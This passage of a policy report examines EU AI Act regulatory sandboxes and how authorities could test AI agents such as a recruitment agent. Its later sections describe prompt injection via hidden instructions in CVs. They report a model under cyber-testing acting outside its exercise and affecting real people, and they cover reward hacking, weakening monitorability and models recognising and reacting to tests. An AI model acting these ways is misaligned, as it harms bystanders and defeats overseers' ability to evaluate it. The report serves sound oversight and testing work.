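A frontier laboratory could gain more from protection from fines than the start-up. If the Commission is right that duties on advanced models begin during training, the laboratory could already have breached them when its agent enters a Union-level sandbox. Article 57 rules out fines for "infringements of this Regulation" but does not specify whether this includes duties concerning the model. The AI Office should settle this in the terms of participation, so that a laboratory could not use a small agent project to avoid fines concerning its whole model.

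### Reasons to stay away

Companies that follow harmonised standards gain a presumption of conformity, which a sandbox cannot give them, and the recruitment start-up could follow the standards without meeting an official. Ahern cites anecdotal evidence from regulatory advisers that large companies with good lawyers and strong testing teams may prefer the standards, because a sandbox could prolong and duplicate their work.

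Small companies may find standards difficult and expensive to apply, so the choice between standards and a sandbox is closer for them. The standards are also late, and sandboxes could fill the gap for now. The maker of an office agent would gain little from either, because it has no high-risk requirements to meet.

Timing may be a bigger deterrent. Under the transitional rules that the European Parliament and Council clarified, a system lawfully on the market before the high-risk requirements begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. A start-up with an agent almost ready in autumn 2027 could spend the last months before that date in a newly opened sandbox, or it could release the agent and postpone having to meet the requirements. Releasing it would often be more attractive commercially, though the advantage might not last. Developers change their agents often, and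 a significant design change would make the requirements apply.

A company also takes a risk by letting officials look for faults, since a serious one could lead to a suspension reported to the AI Office. Some companies will also worry about their trade secrets. The companies most confident in their agents are therefore the most likely to apply, so good sandbox results would be weak evidence about agents that never entered.

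Sandboxes also have competitors. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk answers compliance questions from small companies, and member states must offer them guidance too. Ahern also mentions private "Sandbox-as-a-Service" firms, which provide similar facilities without exposing their customers to regulators. A company that only wants to know whether its agent is high-risk may get an answer more easily elsewhere.

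### Reasons to apply

For a small company, the benefits could still outweigh these drawbacks. It gets free advice from the people who will enforce the law, and can ask them which risks they would expect a careful developer to foresee. Ahern notes that sandboxes could also supply computing power and synthetic datasets. With a large set of realistic invented CVs, the recruitment start-up could test its agent thoroughly without using anyone's personal data.

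The exit report may also help with customers. Employers that buy a recruitment agent have duties under the Act, and a cautious employer might prefer a product that an authority has examined. Ahern quotes a description of Luxembourg's planned sandbox as offering "an assurance of compliance", with notified bodies providing the formal certification. That assurance could be misleading if the project consisted mostly of meetings, but it would have commercial value. The report may also save time where an outside body must assess the system.

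Spain received 44 applications well before the high-risk requirements began, which shows that some companies find the offer attractive. It is harder to tell whether they wanted testing, advice or publicity.

Companies that can choose between countries may also be able to choose how much testing they face. Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which providers seek out the authority that seems least demanding. A start-up with offices in two member states might prefer an authority that proposes four meetings to one that proposes 1,000 test runs, especially if other countries have to recognise the result. An authority that wants to test agents seriously would need to offer companies something in return, such as good facilities or a quick decision.

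### Do sandboxes miss the most capable agents?

Critics could object that selecting for legal uncertainty and giving small companies priority will fill sandboxes with modest products, while the agents that could do the most harm stay outside. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, recommends giving priority to systems that are highly novel, legally uncertain and socially beneficial, but does not include potential for harm among its criteria.

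The objection is only partly right about the selection rules. Capable agents often raise more legal uncertainty than simple ones, because an agent that can do almost any office task is harder to classify than a credit-scoring tool. Priority for small companies changes the order of the queue but excludes no one. The division of supervision is a greater obstacle, because it probably keeps the laboratories' own agents out of national sandboxes while the Union-level alternative remains optional.

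Smaller firms plausibly build most of the agent products that businesses deploy, and build them on the same frontier models. It is much less certain that these products account for most users or hours of work, because the laboratories also sell popular agents.

The shared models do make tests of smaller firms' agents more informative. If the recruitment agent obeys hidden instructions in 20 of 50 CVs, other agents built on the same model may have a similar weakness, and the AI Office would have reason to investigate. But the start-up's agent may have only an inbox and a calendar to work with, so the tests would not show what the model does when it can run code or control other computers. The start-up also normally gets a model only after the laboratory has released it, so many other companies could already be using the model by the time a national sandbox discovered a serious fault in it.

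## What have member states built, and can their authorities test agents?

Few member states, if any, had an AI regulatory sandbox open to new agents in late 2026. In May only Spain had a working one, and its pilot closed in June. Other states may have opened theirs since, but their new deadline is August 2027.

The AI Act requires the AI Office to publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes, but the office does not appear to have done so yet. The available counts come from researchers and go out of date quickly.

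### Counting the sandboxes

The most detailed count is Ahern's, which uses public information from June 2025. Spain's sandbox was running by then. Lithuania, Latvia, Poland, Croatia and Finland were actively preparing theirs, while Hungary, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Czechia had declared what they intended to build. Ahern found no detailed public plans in 16 other states. The count covers 26 states and omits Greece. Marcelin repeated the figures for the European Parliament in April 2026, when they were ten months old.

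Some states without public plans were already working on sandboxes. Ahern put Germany among the 16, although its regulator had begun rehearsing a sandbox in May 2025. Denmark is also among the 16, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), an overview published the same month, gives it as an example of a country with an operational sandbox, probably because Denmark's data protection authority already ran one for products that use AI. Whether that sandbox counts depends on whether the тally includes any sandbox that accepts AI or only those set up under the AI Act.

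Experience with financial technology sandboxes may have helped some states start AI sandboxes early. Of the ten states that had an AI sandbox or had announced plans for one, all but Croatia and Finland had already run a financial technology sandbox, compared with roughly half of the other 16. But this experience mostly prepares officials for procedural work, such as selecting applicants and agreeing plans with them, and would not teach them how to test whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a CV.

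Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that member states shared their experiences with sandboxes at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, a week after the Commission published its detailed rules. The preamble to those rules, which Europalov reproduces, encourages states to run pilots before they have formally designated their authorities. Spain and Germany had already done something like this, in quite different ways.

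### How Spain chose twelve systems

Spain's pilot predates the AI Act, so participants were practising for requirements that were not yet binding. In November 2023, the government issued Royal Decree 817/2023, which set the terms for companies to take part. The government worked closely with the European Commission, which wanted to see how a sandbox might operate.

The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2024) announced the first call on 20 December 2024 and limited it to high-risk systems. It gave companies one month to apply and later added a week. The ministry reports 44 applications, while AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, reports 41 proposals. Three applications may have been incomplete or withdrawn, but neither body explains the difference.

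Innovation or technical complexity counted for 20 per cent of an applicant's score, according to Ahern. The ministry also wanted variety, so that it could learn how the Act would work in different sectors. Its Spanish announcement of April 2025, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas*, lists the 12 systems it provisionally selected:

- **Essential services:** a credit-scoring system that uses bank transactions, and a system that processes transcripts of emergency calls in Galicia
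- **Biometrics:** an age check for vending machines, and facial recognition for crowded places
- **Employment:** a ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs, and a tool that matches freelancers with projects
- **Critical infrastructure:** a system that detects incidents in transport, and a cybersecurity system for the electricity network
- **Machinery:** an Airbus assistant that answers operators' questions about their work instructions
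- **Medical devices:** a platform for treating sleep problems, and a telephone assistant that monitors patients
- **Diagnostics:** a system that assesses the risk of metabolic diseases such as diabetes

None of these was clearly an AI agent. Most produce a score, a match or an alert and leave the next step to someone else. The Airbus assistant answers questions about a document the operator has selected. It could look like an agent because it uses Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, but it does not order parts or change a machine's settings.

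Tucuvi's telephone assistant, LOLA, comes closest to an agent. It phones patients and conducts the follow-up conversation itself. A call involves many steps, and misunderstanding an early answer could affect everything that follows, as with the recruitment agent. But the ministry's description mentions no tools other than the telephone. An assistant that could also change a prescription or book a hospital bed would raise far more of the questions that agents raise.

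It is unclear whether agents are absent because Spain rejected them or because none applied. Applications closed in January 2025, when far fewer companies sold agents, and the ministry did not publish descriptions of the proposals it rejected.

### What the participants did

The work began in April 2025 and had three phases. Participants first received training and advice on their obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally verified that they complied with the Act. The data protection agency and the agency for medicines and medical devices also took part. In June 2025, Spain appointed 40 independent experts from universities, professional bodies and companies to give technical advice and prepare training material.

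An introductory guide that came out of the pilot describes the method as "conformity assessment simulations" (AESIA, 2025). A company, helped by advisers, would go through the check it must eventually make before selling its system. The check covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which are difficult to judge without running the system, but the company can run the system itself and show the advisers the results. Neither the guide nor the ministry's announcements describe officials operating a system or report any error rates or failures.

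The available evidence therefore suggests a compliance exercise that included some technical work. Participants had to adapt their products, and the ministry provided technical advisers to answer questions about adapting algorithms. But an outsider could not judge from the public record whether LOLA handles a confused patient safely.

The pilot ended on 12 June 2026, about 14 months after it began. According to the ministry's closing announcement, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), the secretary of state handed out diplomas for 11 systems. The diplomas show only that these systems completed the programme. The announcement does not explain what happened to the twelfth system.

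If a state opened a sandbox in August 2027 and took as long as Spain did with its pilot, its first participants would finish in October 2028, ten months after the requirements for recruitment agents and other listed uses start to apply. Later sandboxes should be faster, since Spain was doing this for the first time and wrote guides along the way, but they would need to be several times faster to finish before the requirements start.

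### The sixteen guides

The pilot's main public product is a set of 16 guides, which the government announced in December 2025 in AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published*. Officials had prepared early versions before the project started, and participants helped improve them by using them. ECIJA's *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, divides the set into introductory, technical and self-assessment guides. The technical guides follow the duties in the Act and include separate guides on risk management, human oversight, data, transparency, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and record-keeping.

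The guides are not binding. AESIA presents them as practical recommendations for use until harmonised standards are ready. It planned to update them once the 2026 amendment became law.

Several of these subjects are very important for agents. For example, the maker of the recruitment agent needs to decide what to log and when a recruiter can step in, whatever the system is called. But the five invented systems the guides use as examples throughout are not much like the recruitment agent. They record employees' attendance using biometrics, evaluate staff for promotion, decide on social benefits, estimate whether a police complaint is false, and control an insulin pump.

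The insulin pump is the most useful of these for an agent developer, because it repeatedly measures, decides and acts without waiting for approval. But it can only choose a dose and send an alarm. None of the five examples has the problems of an agent with an inbox, which reads text written by strangers and may combine its tools in ways its maker did not plan.

### What comes next in Spain

The Spanish government approved an AI bill on 26 May 2026. According to *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, AESIA would run the sandbox that the AI Act requires, and other competent authorities could set up their own in the areas they supervise. An authority would have to demonstrate sufficient resources and publish annual reports. The bill also involves the authorities that protect fundamental rights. At the pilot's closing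 event, AESIA announced that it would open new calls under this framework.

This would make Spain's system broader but more complicated. Ponce Solé (2026), in a Spanish public-law journal, examines national, regional and municipal sandbox rules and concludes that they need better coordination, clearer governance and stronger safeguards. Ponce Solé also warns of regulatory capture, in which officials come to favour the companies they supervise. That seems a real danger in a programme that measures its success partly by how many companies complete it.

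### Germany's rehearsal

Germany simulated a sandbox before opening a real one. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecommunications and energy, launched the project in May 2025 with the digital ministry of the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner. The final report followed in March 2026.

The German partners simulated the requirements, processes and difficulties that a sandbox authority would face, to find out how to run the programme. Their simulation did not include an office for an agent to work in.

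The partners worked with two real cases from medical AI and produced a document that sets out the high-risk requirements for medical devices that use AI. The document is valuable for manufacturers, who must satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act, but it is mainly a legal result. The regulator's account does not identify either case as an agent or mention tests of how the products behaved.

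The choice of partners may prove the most useful part for agents. A recruitment agent in Germany would need attention from both the AI regulator and a data protection authority, which could easily give the company conflicting advice. Officials who have already worked through two cases together are less likely to do so, though they would still need somebody to run the agent.

### Luxembourg and the question of who should run a sandbox

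Luxembourg had only declared its intentions when Ahern surveyed it. Unlike the Spanish and German projects, its plans would give companies a single point of contact, so a start-up would not have to work out which of several regulators to approach. Luxembourg also differs in having researchers who work specifically on the technical side. *The Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) proposes a framework to support technical assessment in AI sandboxes. Most of the team works at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, and the rest at the University of Luxembourg.

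A research proposal for an assessment framework argues that current methods are fragmented. An authority that wants to test a recruitment agent has to gather tests from different sources, and a neighbouring authority may choose different ones. Shared tools would help, but Luxembourg's officials would still have to adopt the framework and learn to use it, and the proposal does not give them a working test laboratory.

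| | Spain | Germany | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Digital ministry for the pilot; AESIA for the next sandbox | Bundesnetzagentur, with Hesse's digital ministry and the data protection commissioner | Planned, with one contact point for companies |
| Legal powers | Royal decree for the pilot; AI bill for later sandboxes | Rehearsal only | Government promised legislation in 2025 |
| Technical facilities | No dedicated laboratory apparent | No dedicated laboratory apparent | Researchers have proposed an assessment framework |
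| Staff | 40 outside experts alongside officials | Officials from three bodies; number unclear | Unclear |
| Sectors | Seven high-risk areas | Medical AI | Unclear |
| Agents | None clearly; one telephone assistant comes close | None identified | Not yet open when surveyed |

Other countries have chosen different kinds of operators. Finland gave the job to Traficom, its transport and communications agency, and hoped to have the rules in force by February 2026. Lithuania's innovation agency and communications regulator would share the work, and Latvia planned to place its sandbox under a national AI centre. Malta can adapt a "technology assurance" sandbox that its digital innovation authority has run since 2022.

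Czechia chose its standards agency to run its sandbox. Ahern sees an advantage in this, because a sandbox authority might otherwise interpret a requirement differently from the harmonised standard, and a company that had followed its advice would then have to redo its work. For testing agents, though, the operator's legal specialism probably matters less than whether it can hire or borrow engineers.

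### Borrowing expertise and equipment

The EU already pays for a lot of technical help that national authorities could use. EUSAiR (EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI), a two-year project that cooperates with the AI Office, develops common frameworks for sandboxes and tries to improve the technical and legal skills of the people who will run them.

EUSAiR also organised pilots between October 2025 and June 2026, with room for up to 90 use cases, many more than Spain offered. Companies of any size and from any sector could apply to test their systems in real or simulated environments and get expert advice on the AI Act. An office agent that is not high-risk could therefore have applied too. But 90 was the maximum, and the number of places is a poor measure of how deeply anyone examined each product. The pilots were also meant as preparation for sandboxes, so a company that wants the AI Act's written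 proof or its protection from fines still needs a competent authority.

Physical equipment comes from the four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, large sites where companies can try out AI products for agriculture, health, manufacturing, and cities in realistic conditions. The Future of Life Institute puts their combined funding at more than €220 million over five years, from the Commission and member states. Split evenly, each would get about €11 million a year, far more than a small country is likely to spend on its sandbox.

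An authority can supervise a project at one of these facilities. The European Commission's draft rules included this option, and the adopted preamble keeps it. A company like Tucuvi could test its telephone assistant at the health facility while a national authority supervised, so the authority would not need its own laboratory.

This would work less well for the recruitment agent, because none of the four facilities specialises in office work. Its maker needs realistic CVs, an email system that cannot reach the outside world, and a way to record the agent's actions. These are cheap compared with a test farm or a factory floor, but someone has to build and maintain them. Agents that write code, make purchases or handle customer complaints, which are among the most obvious commercial uses, also need test environments that someone has to build and maintain.

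The preamble also mentions AI Factories, which offer access to supercomputers, and the European Digital Innovation Hubs, more than 150 regional centres where companies can get advice and try a technology before investing in it. How these services fit together is not obvious. The Future of Life Institute reads the EU's 2025 action plan as giving the hubs a role in helping companies reach sandboxes. Ahern reads the same plan as moving the hubs away from compliance and towards spreading the use of AI, and recommends an EU audit of the services so that companies can tell which one they need.

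### Do authorities have the people?

Staffing is probably the greatest constraint. Ahern notes that financial sandboxes proved extremely resource-intensive because supervision is so hands-on, and that an AI authority needs technical, legal and ethical expertise at once. Companies may also lose trust in officials who don't understand their products.

Agents increase the workload. If an authority runs the recruitment agent on 1,000 invented applications and someone spends 15 minutes reading the record of each run, the reading takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Discussing the results with the company and repeating the test after a fix take more time. The authority can reduce the reading by having software sort the records and staff check only a sample, but it then needs someone who can judge whether the software missed anything important.

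Spain's 40 advisers show that a government can bring in outside expertise for a limited period. That was a generous number for 12 systems, although the advisers also had to write training material and presumably kept their other jobs. But advice is different from testing, because an adviser can tell an agent's maker to check for hidden instructions without spending a week trying to trick the agent.

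Even with this help, Spain accepted only about a quarter of its applicants. An authority that tested each agent for several weeks would have to accept even fewer, or rely on the companies' own results for most agents. The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities sufficient resources, but it sets no minimum number of engineers. Spain's bill would make authorities show that they have enough, which is a good idea if someone is willing to tell an authority when it falls short.

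### Computing power and access to models

A lack of computing power need not prevent an authority from testing agents. The recruitment start-up rents a model that runs on the supplier's machines, so an authority testing the agent needs an account with the supplier and a budget to pay for it. The authority needs powerful computers only if it wants to run the model itself, which is possible with open-weight models, whose developers let others download them. This might make sense where a project involves confidential data or the authority wants the model to stay exactly the same between tests. An AI Factory could provide the machines.

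Access to the model is harder to get. In the Spanish pilot, Airbus built its assistant on Gemini, a model made by Google. Spanish officials could ask Airbus how it selected the documents, what instructions it gave the model, and what happened when an operator asked an unclear question. If the assistant invented a step in a safety procedure, Airbus could change the instructions or add a check, but neither Airbus nor the officials could examine how Google had trained Gemini. A ten-person start-up would have even less influence over its supplier than a large company like Airbus.

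An authority can still count an agent's failures without seeing inside the model. On this evidence, a well-organised authority could probably test a fairly simple agent if it hired outside engineers and the company cooperated. No published result from Spain or Germany shows that either has done so. The EU also seems far from having common methods for testing agents. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives expert advice to the Commission and the AI Board, discussed agents as one possible subject for its future work.

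### Will companies choose the easiest sandbox?

These differences in capacity add to the risk of sandbox arbitrage, as Marcelin also warns. Ahern notes that an authority might attract companies because it has a reputation for being friendly to technology, or because it knows so little about their products that they expect little scrutiny.

Companies can already look for a sandbox abroad, and Spain's pilot included a French participant. This is no sign of regulatory arbitrage, since no other country had an AI Act sandbox. Companies may realistically be tempted by arbitrage from August 2027, when they should have a choice of authorities.

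The Commission's rules are meant to limit differences between national sandboxes. All authorities should apply the same selection criteria and use the AI Board's templates, and the Board and the Commission are to evaluate the sandboxes, possibly with help from an independent body. These measures should prevent the most obvious differences, such as one country admitting anyone who applies while another requires a finished product.

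They are much less likely to equalise the testing behind the reports. The rules would work better here if the Board's templates required authorities to state who ran the tests, how many runs there were and what the tests did not cover. A reader in another country could then see how limited the testing behind a report was.

There are also reasons to think arbitrage will stay modest. Because a sandbox does not end in approval, a company gains less from a lenient authority than it would under a licensing system, and a market surveillance authority in another country can still inspect its product. Some companies will prefer a demanding authority because they want to find faults before their customers do. Ahern accepts that some competition between sandboxes may be healthy, and expects companies to value efficient and knowledgeable authorities.

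The more likely problem is that authorities compete by requiring less of companies. Thorough testing of an agent takes up the company's time as well as the authority's, and a country that wants to attract start-ups will be reluctant to become known for it. Recent EU policy on sandboxes in general adds to this pressure. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on them, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) interprets as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed common principles on 4 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. The principles are non-binding and include a call for governments to keep the administrative burden low for both authorities and innovators.

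Joint sandboxes could ease both the shortage of staff and the competition between countries. Several small states could share one team of engineers and one set of test environments, and a company would have fewer authorities to play off against each other. The AI Act allows this and the Commission's rules encourage it. But in June 2025 Ahern found no sign that any states were pursuing the option, and the few attempts at cross-border sandboxes in finance are not promising.

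## How would a supervised test of an agent work, and what could it show?

Suppose an authority has found engineers to help it, and the recruitment start-up has agreed to a sandbox plan that includes serious testing. The start-up's agent can use an inbox, a candidate database and a calendar. Both sides want to know how often the agent does something harmful, such as rejecting a candidate without a recruiter's approval or sending one applicant's details to another.

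*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for deriving a supervised test from the AI Act, although its worked example of a full technical test is a street camera rather than an agent. The method separates controls from testing. Controls are the safeguards and procedures a provider should have in place, which officials check by reading documents and inspecting how the company works. Testing means running the system and measuring what it does. The paper assigns this work to technical experts, typically from outside the authority, or to the provider under their guidance.

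An inspection of the start-up's controls could find a clear written rule that a recruiter approves every rejection, but a test could show that the agent sends one in fifty of them without asking the recruiter.

The testing has six stages. The experts and the provider decide what to examine, match each aim to a type of test, and link each test to a standard or published method. Then they build the test environment, run the tests, and write up the results for discussion with the authority. The first three stages are done on paper, but they largely determine which faults the tests can find.

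### From legal requirements to test tasks

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out the requirements for high-risk systems. They apply to credit scoring and medical devices as much as to agents, so someone has to work out what they mean for an agent that can use email.

CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note from the University of Florence based on a workshop and written contributions, is more specific about agents. It recommends that providers test operational boundaries, define escalation thresholds, and design feasible and timely intervention points. For the recruitment agent, a boundary might allow it to add interviews to the calendar but not delete other meetings. An escalation threshold might require it to ask a person when it can't tell whether a foreign degree qualifies. An intervention point could be a pause between drafting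 a rejection and sending it.

The requirements could then become tests like these:

| Requirement | What the testers do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Set tasks that the agent could finish faster by exceeding its permissions | It uses a tool or account outside its limits |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Ask someone who did not watch a run to explain a rejection from the logs | The person cannot work out what the agent read and did |
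| Human oversight (Article 14) | Submit doubtful cases, and press "stop" in the middle of a task | The agent decides alone, or emails continue to go out |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Submit applications that experienced recruiters have already ranked | A strong candidate falls below an agreed position |
| Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Hide instructions in CVs, change their layout, and make the calendar fail halfway through a booking | The agent obeys the instruction, changes its ranking for no good reason, or books someone twice |

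When testing whether an agent escalates the right cases, testers need to count the unnecessary questions it asks as well as the ones it should have asked but didn't. An agent that refers every case to a recruiter will never miss an escalation, but a recruiter who gets 200 questions a day will soon approve them without reading them.

A test of the stop button can mislead in a similar way. If the recruiter presses it when the agent has written 100 emails and sent 60, the other 40 may already be waiting in the mail system and still go out, even though the agent stops at once. The testers should check that the agent has stopped, then check the outgoing mail ten minutes later.

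Error recovery depends on what the agent assumes when a tool returns no clear result. Suppose the calendar accepts a booking but crashes before confirming it. If the agent assumes the booking failed, it will try again and may book the candidate twice. If it always assumes success, some candidates will have no interview. A careful agent checks the calendar before deciding whether to try again.

Human oversight also depends on how well people do the overseeing. CybeRights Center wants sandboxes to establish how well operators need to understand a system and, where local authorities use AI, whether their staff can stop it. The start-up's testers could have real recruiters review 400 draft rejections, plant errors in 40 of them, and count how many the recruiters catch. If they catch 20, the approval step prevents only half of the wrongful rejections, even if the agent always waits for approval.

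### Building an invented office

The testers next set up an isolated environment to run the agent in. It contains a mail server that accepts messages but delivers none, a calendar full of invented colleagues, and a database of several thousand invented applications. If the start-up rents its model, the environment must permit a connection to the supplier and no others.

A recent accident shows why isolation matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating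 dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of runs, and a review of how it designs its tests and test environments.

A recruitment agent is much less alarming to test, but it can still contact a stranger if it has access to email. An address that a tester makes up for a fictional applicant may well belong to a real person.

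Next, the testers fix the versions of the model, the agent's instructions, its tools and permissions, and the test data. Buscemi and colleagues call for a tamper-evident log of the data, code versions, parameters and results. Without fixed versions, a supplier could update the model in the third week, and the testers would unknowingly combine results from two different agents. If a supplier doesn't offer a fixed version, the testers can repeat a few reference tasks every day and watch for sudden changes in the results.

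One contributor to the CybeRights Center note objects to calling sandboxes laboratories because they typically lack a research question, a hypothesis, or a method that guarantees reproducible results. That may be true of most sandbox projects, but one that tests an agent can answer much of the objection with fairly little effort. It can write down its research question before the test and save the whole invented office so that another team can repeat the test. The second team should find a similar failure rate, though not identical emails, because language models vary their output.

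### Repeated runs, records and graders

Because of this variation, one run of each task isn't enough. Mythos 5 stayed within the exercise in 34 of the 43 AISI runs. If each run carried the same risk, a team that stopped after five runs would have had about a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The testers should log what the agent read and did, how each tool responded, and the state of the mailbox, database and calendar at the end of every run. The agent's own summary can't replace these records, because an agent that has double-booked someone may report that all went well. Its written reasoning can help explain a failure, but is becoming less reliable for detecting one. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on its tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible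 to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Testers then have to grade the runs. A short program can check whether an email was sent before a recruiter approved it, but deciding whether a rejection letter misleads the candidate takes judgement. People would take far too long to read tens of thousands of records, so testers usually have to rely on another AI model for most of the grading and check its work.

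AISI did this with an automated monitor that looked for cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much the monitor missed by trying it on cheating that staff had identified by hand. AISI still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The recruitment team could do the same with a few hundred runs that recruiters have graded.

### Agreeing on failure thresholds

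Before the first run, the start-up and the authority should agree which results would be unacceptable. Otherwise they will be strongly tempted to explain failures away, especially after putting months into the project.

The thresholds should differ by type of failure. The parties might accept an agent that misreads a date in 1 per cent of applications if candidates can easily correct the error, but presumably not one that sends medical information to the wrong person that often. They could therefore require that the agent make no such disclosure in 3,000 runs, and set a looser limit for misread dates. Software cannot make these choices for them. Buscemi and colleagues accept that their tools cannot determine which questions to ask or how much weight the answers deserve.

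The parties should also fix the number of runs and the grounds for discarding one, such as a crash of the mail server. An agent that does something harmful in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. If the start-up can repeat the whole set 20 times and submit the best result, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one set without a failure.

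### The statistics of rare failures

Suppose the agent completes 300 runs without a harmful act. It would be a mistake to conclude that it never commits one.

Let *p* be the chance of a harmful act in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

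For 300 runs, the bound is about 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the result is also compatible with a rate just under 1 per cent. If employers use the agent for 10,000 tasks a month, it could commit up to about 100 harmful acts a month, even though it committed none in the test.

To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the testers would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back down. These numbers also assume that the grader catches every harmful act. If it catches only 80 per cent, the bound after 300 apparently clean runs is about 1.25 per cent.

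The same arithmetic gives the chance that a test reveals a problem at all:

| True rate of harmful acts | Expected in 10,000 tasks | Chance of seeing one in 300 runs | In 3,000 runs | In 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Testers can do much better by concentrating on dangerous situations. If the agent obeys hidden instructions in 20 of 50 manipulated CVs, its true rate on such CVs is probably between 26 and 55 per cent. That range is wide, but even the low end is high enough to show that the agent isn't ready.

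It takes more testing to show that a repair has worked. Suppose the start-up adds a filter and the agent then resists all of 50 new manipulated CVs. The upper bound on the manipulation's success rate is still nearly 6 per cent. If 50 of the 10,000 applicants each month hide an instruction, about three of them could still succeed. That number would rise if more applicants tried it, and more will if they hear that it works.

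### When runs are too similar or unrealistic

The upper bound of 1 per cent assumes 300 independent runs. A team might instead write 30 CVs and run the agent ten times on each. If the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the CV, ten runs on the same CV give no more information than one. The team then has 30 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to 9.5 per cent.

Repeated runs on the same CV usually add some information. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per CV and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same CV. With ten runs per CV and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound is a little over 5 per cent. Three hundred different CVs would be better, though they may also resemble each other if one language model wrote them all.

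Correlation also means that errors after release can come in clusters, which an average error rate doesn't show. An agent that misunderstands a foreign qualification may average one mistake in every thousand applications, yet reject every nurse from one country in the week a hospital is recruiting abroad.

Even a large, varied set of test tasks can differ from real work in important ways. Invented applicants tend to attach the right documents and answer the question, while real ones send photographs of certificates, apply twice under different names, or reply to an interview invitation by asking about another job.

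The best available evidence on how well tests predict later behaviour comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used how often the new model misbehaved as a forecast, then compared it with what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and 20 types of misbehaviour.

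The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a type of misbehaviour became much more or less common, the method usually predicted the direction of the change. But the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of what it calls "calculator hacking", and the real figure was 35.2. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the job properly.

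Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, including tools that did not behave realistically. Williams and colleagues estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real environment. The testers of the recruitment agent should therefore take as much care with the fake calendar and mail server as with the CVs.

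The start-up's forecasts would probably be worse than OpenAI's. Most of the OpenAI study concerned single replies in chat, whereas the agent performs long tasks in which errors accumulate. OpenAI also had records of real use, which a company doesn't have before it releases a product. An employer could supply old applications if data protection law allows it. Public data may also help, since Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts from a public collection of chats.

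### When the agent recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would once deployed. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, puts this assumption in doubt.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It asked 12 models to classify 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would pick out the test about 89 per cent of the time. In each family of commercial models, the newest scored highest.

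In that study, the researchers asked the models directly whether they were being evaluated, but models also consider this without being asked. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

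In the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic tried to measure how often the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than just considering it. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each test record, and a judge scored the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of records, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models. cheema reasonably objects that the card gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

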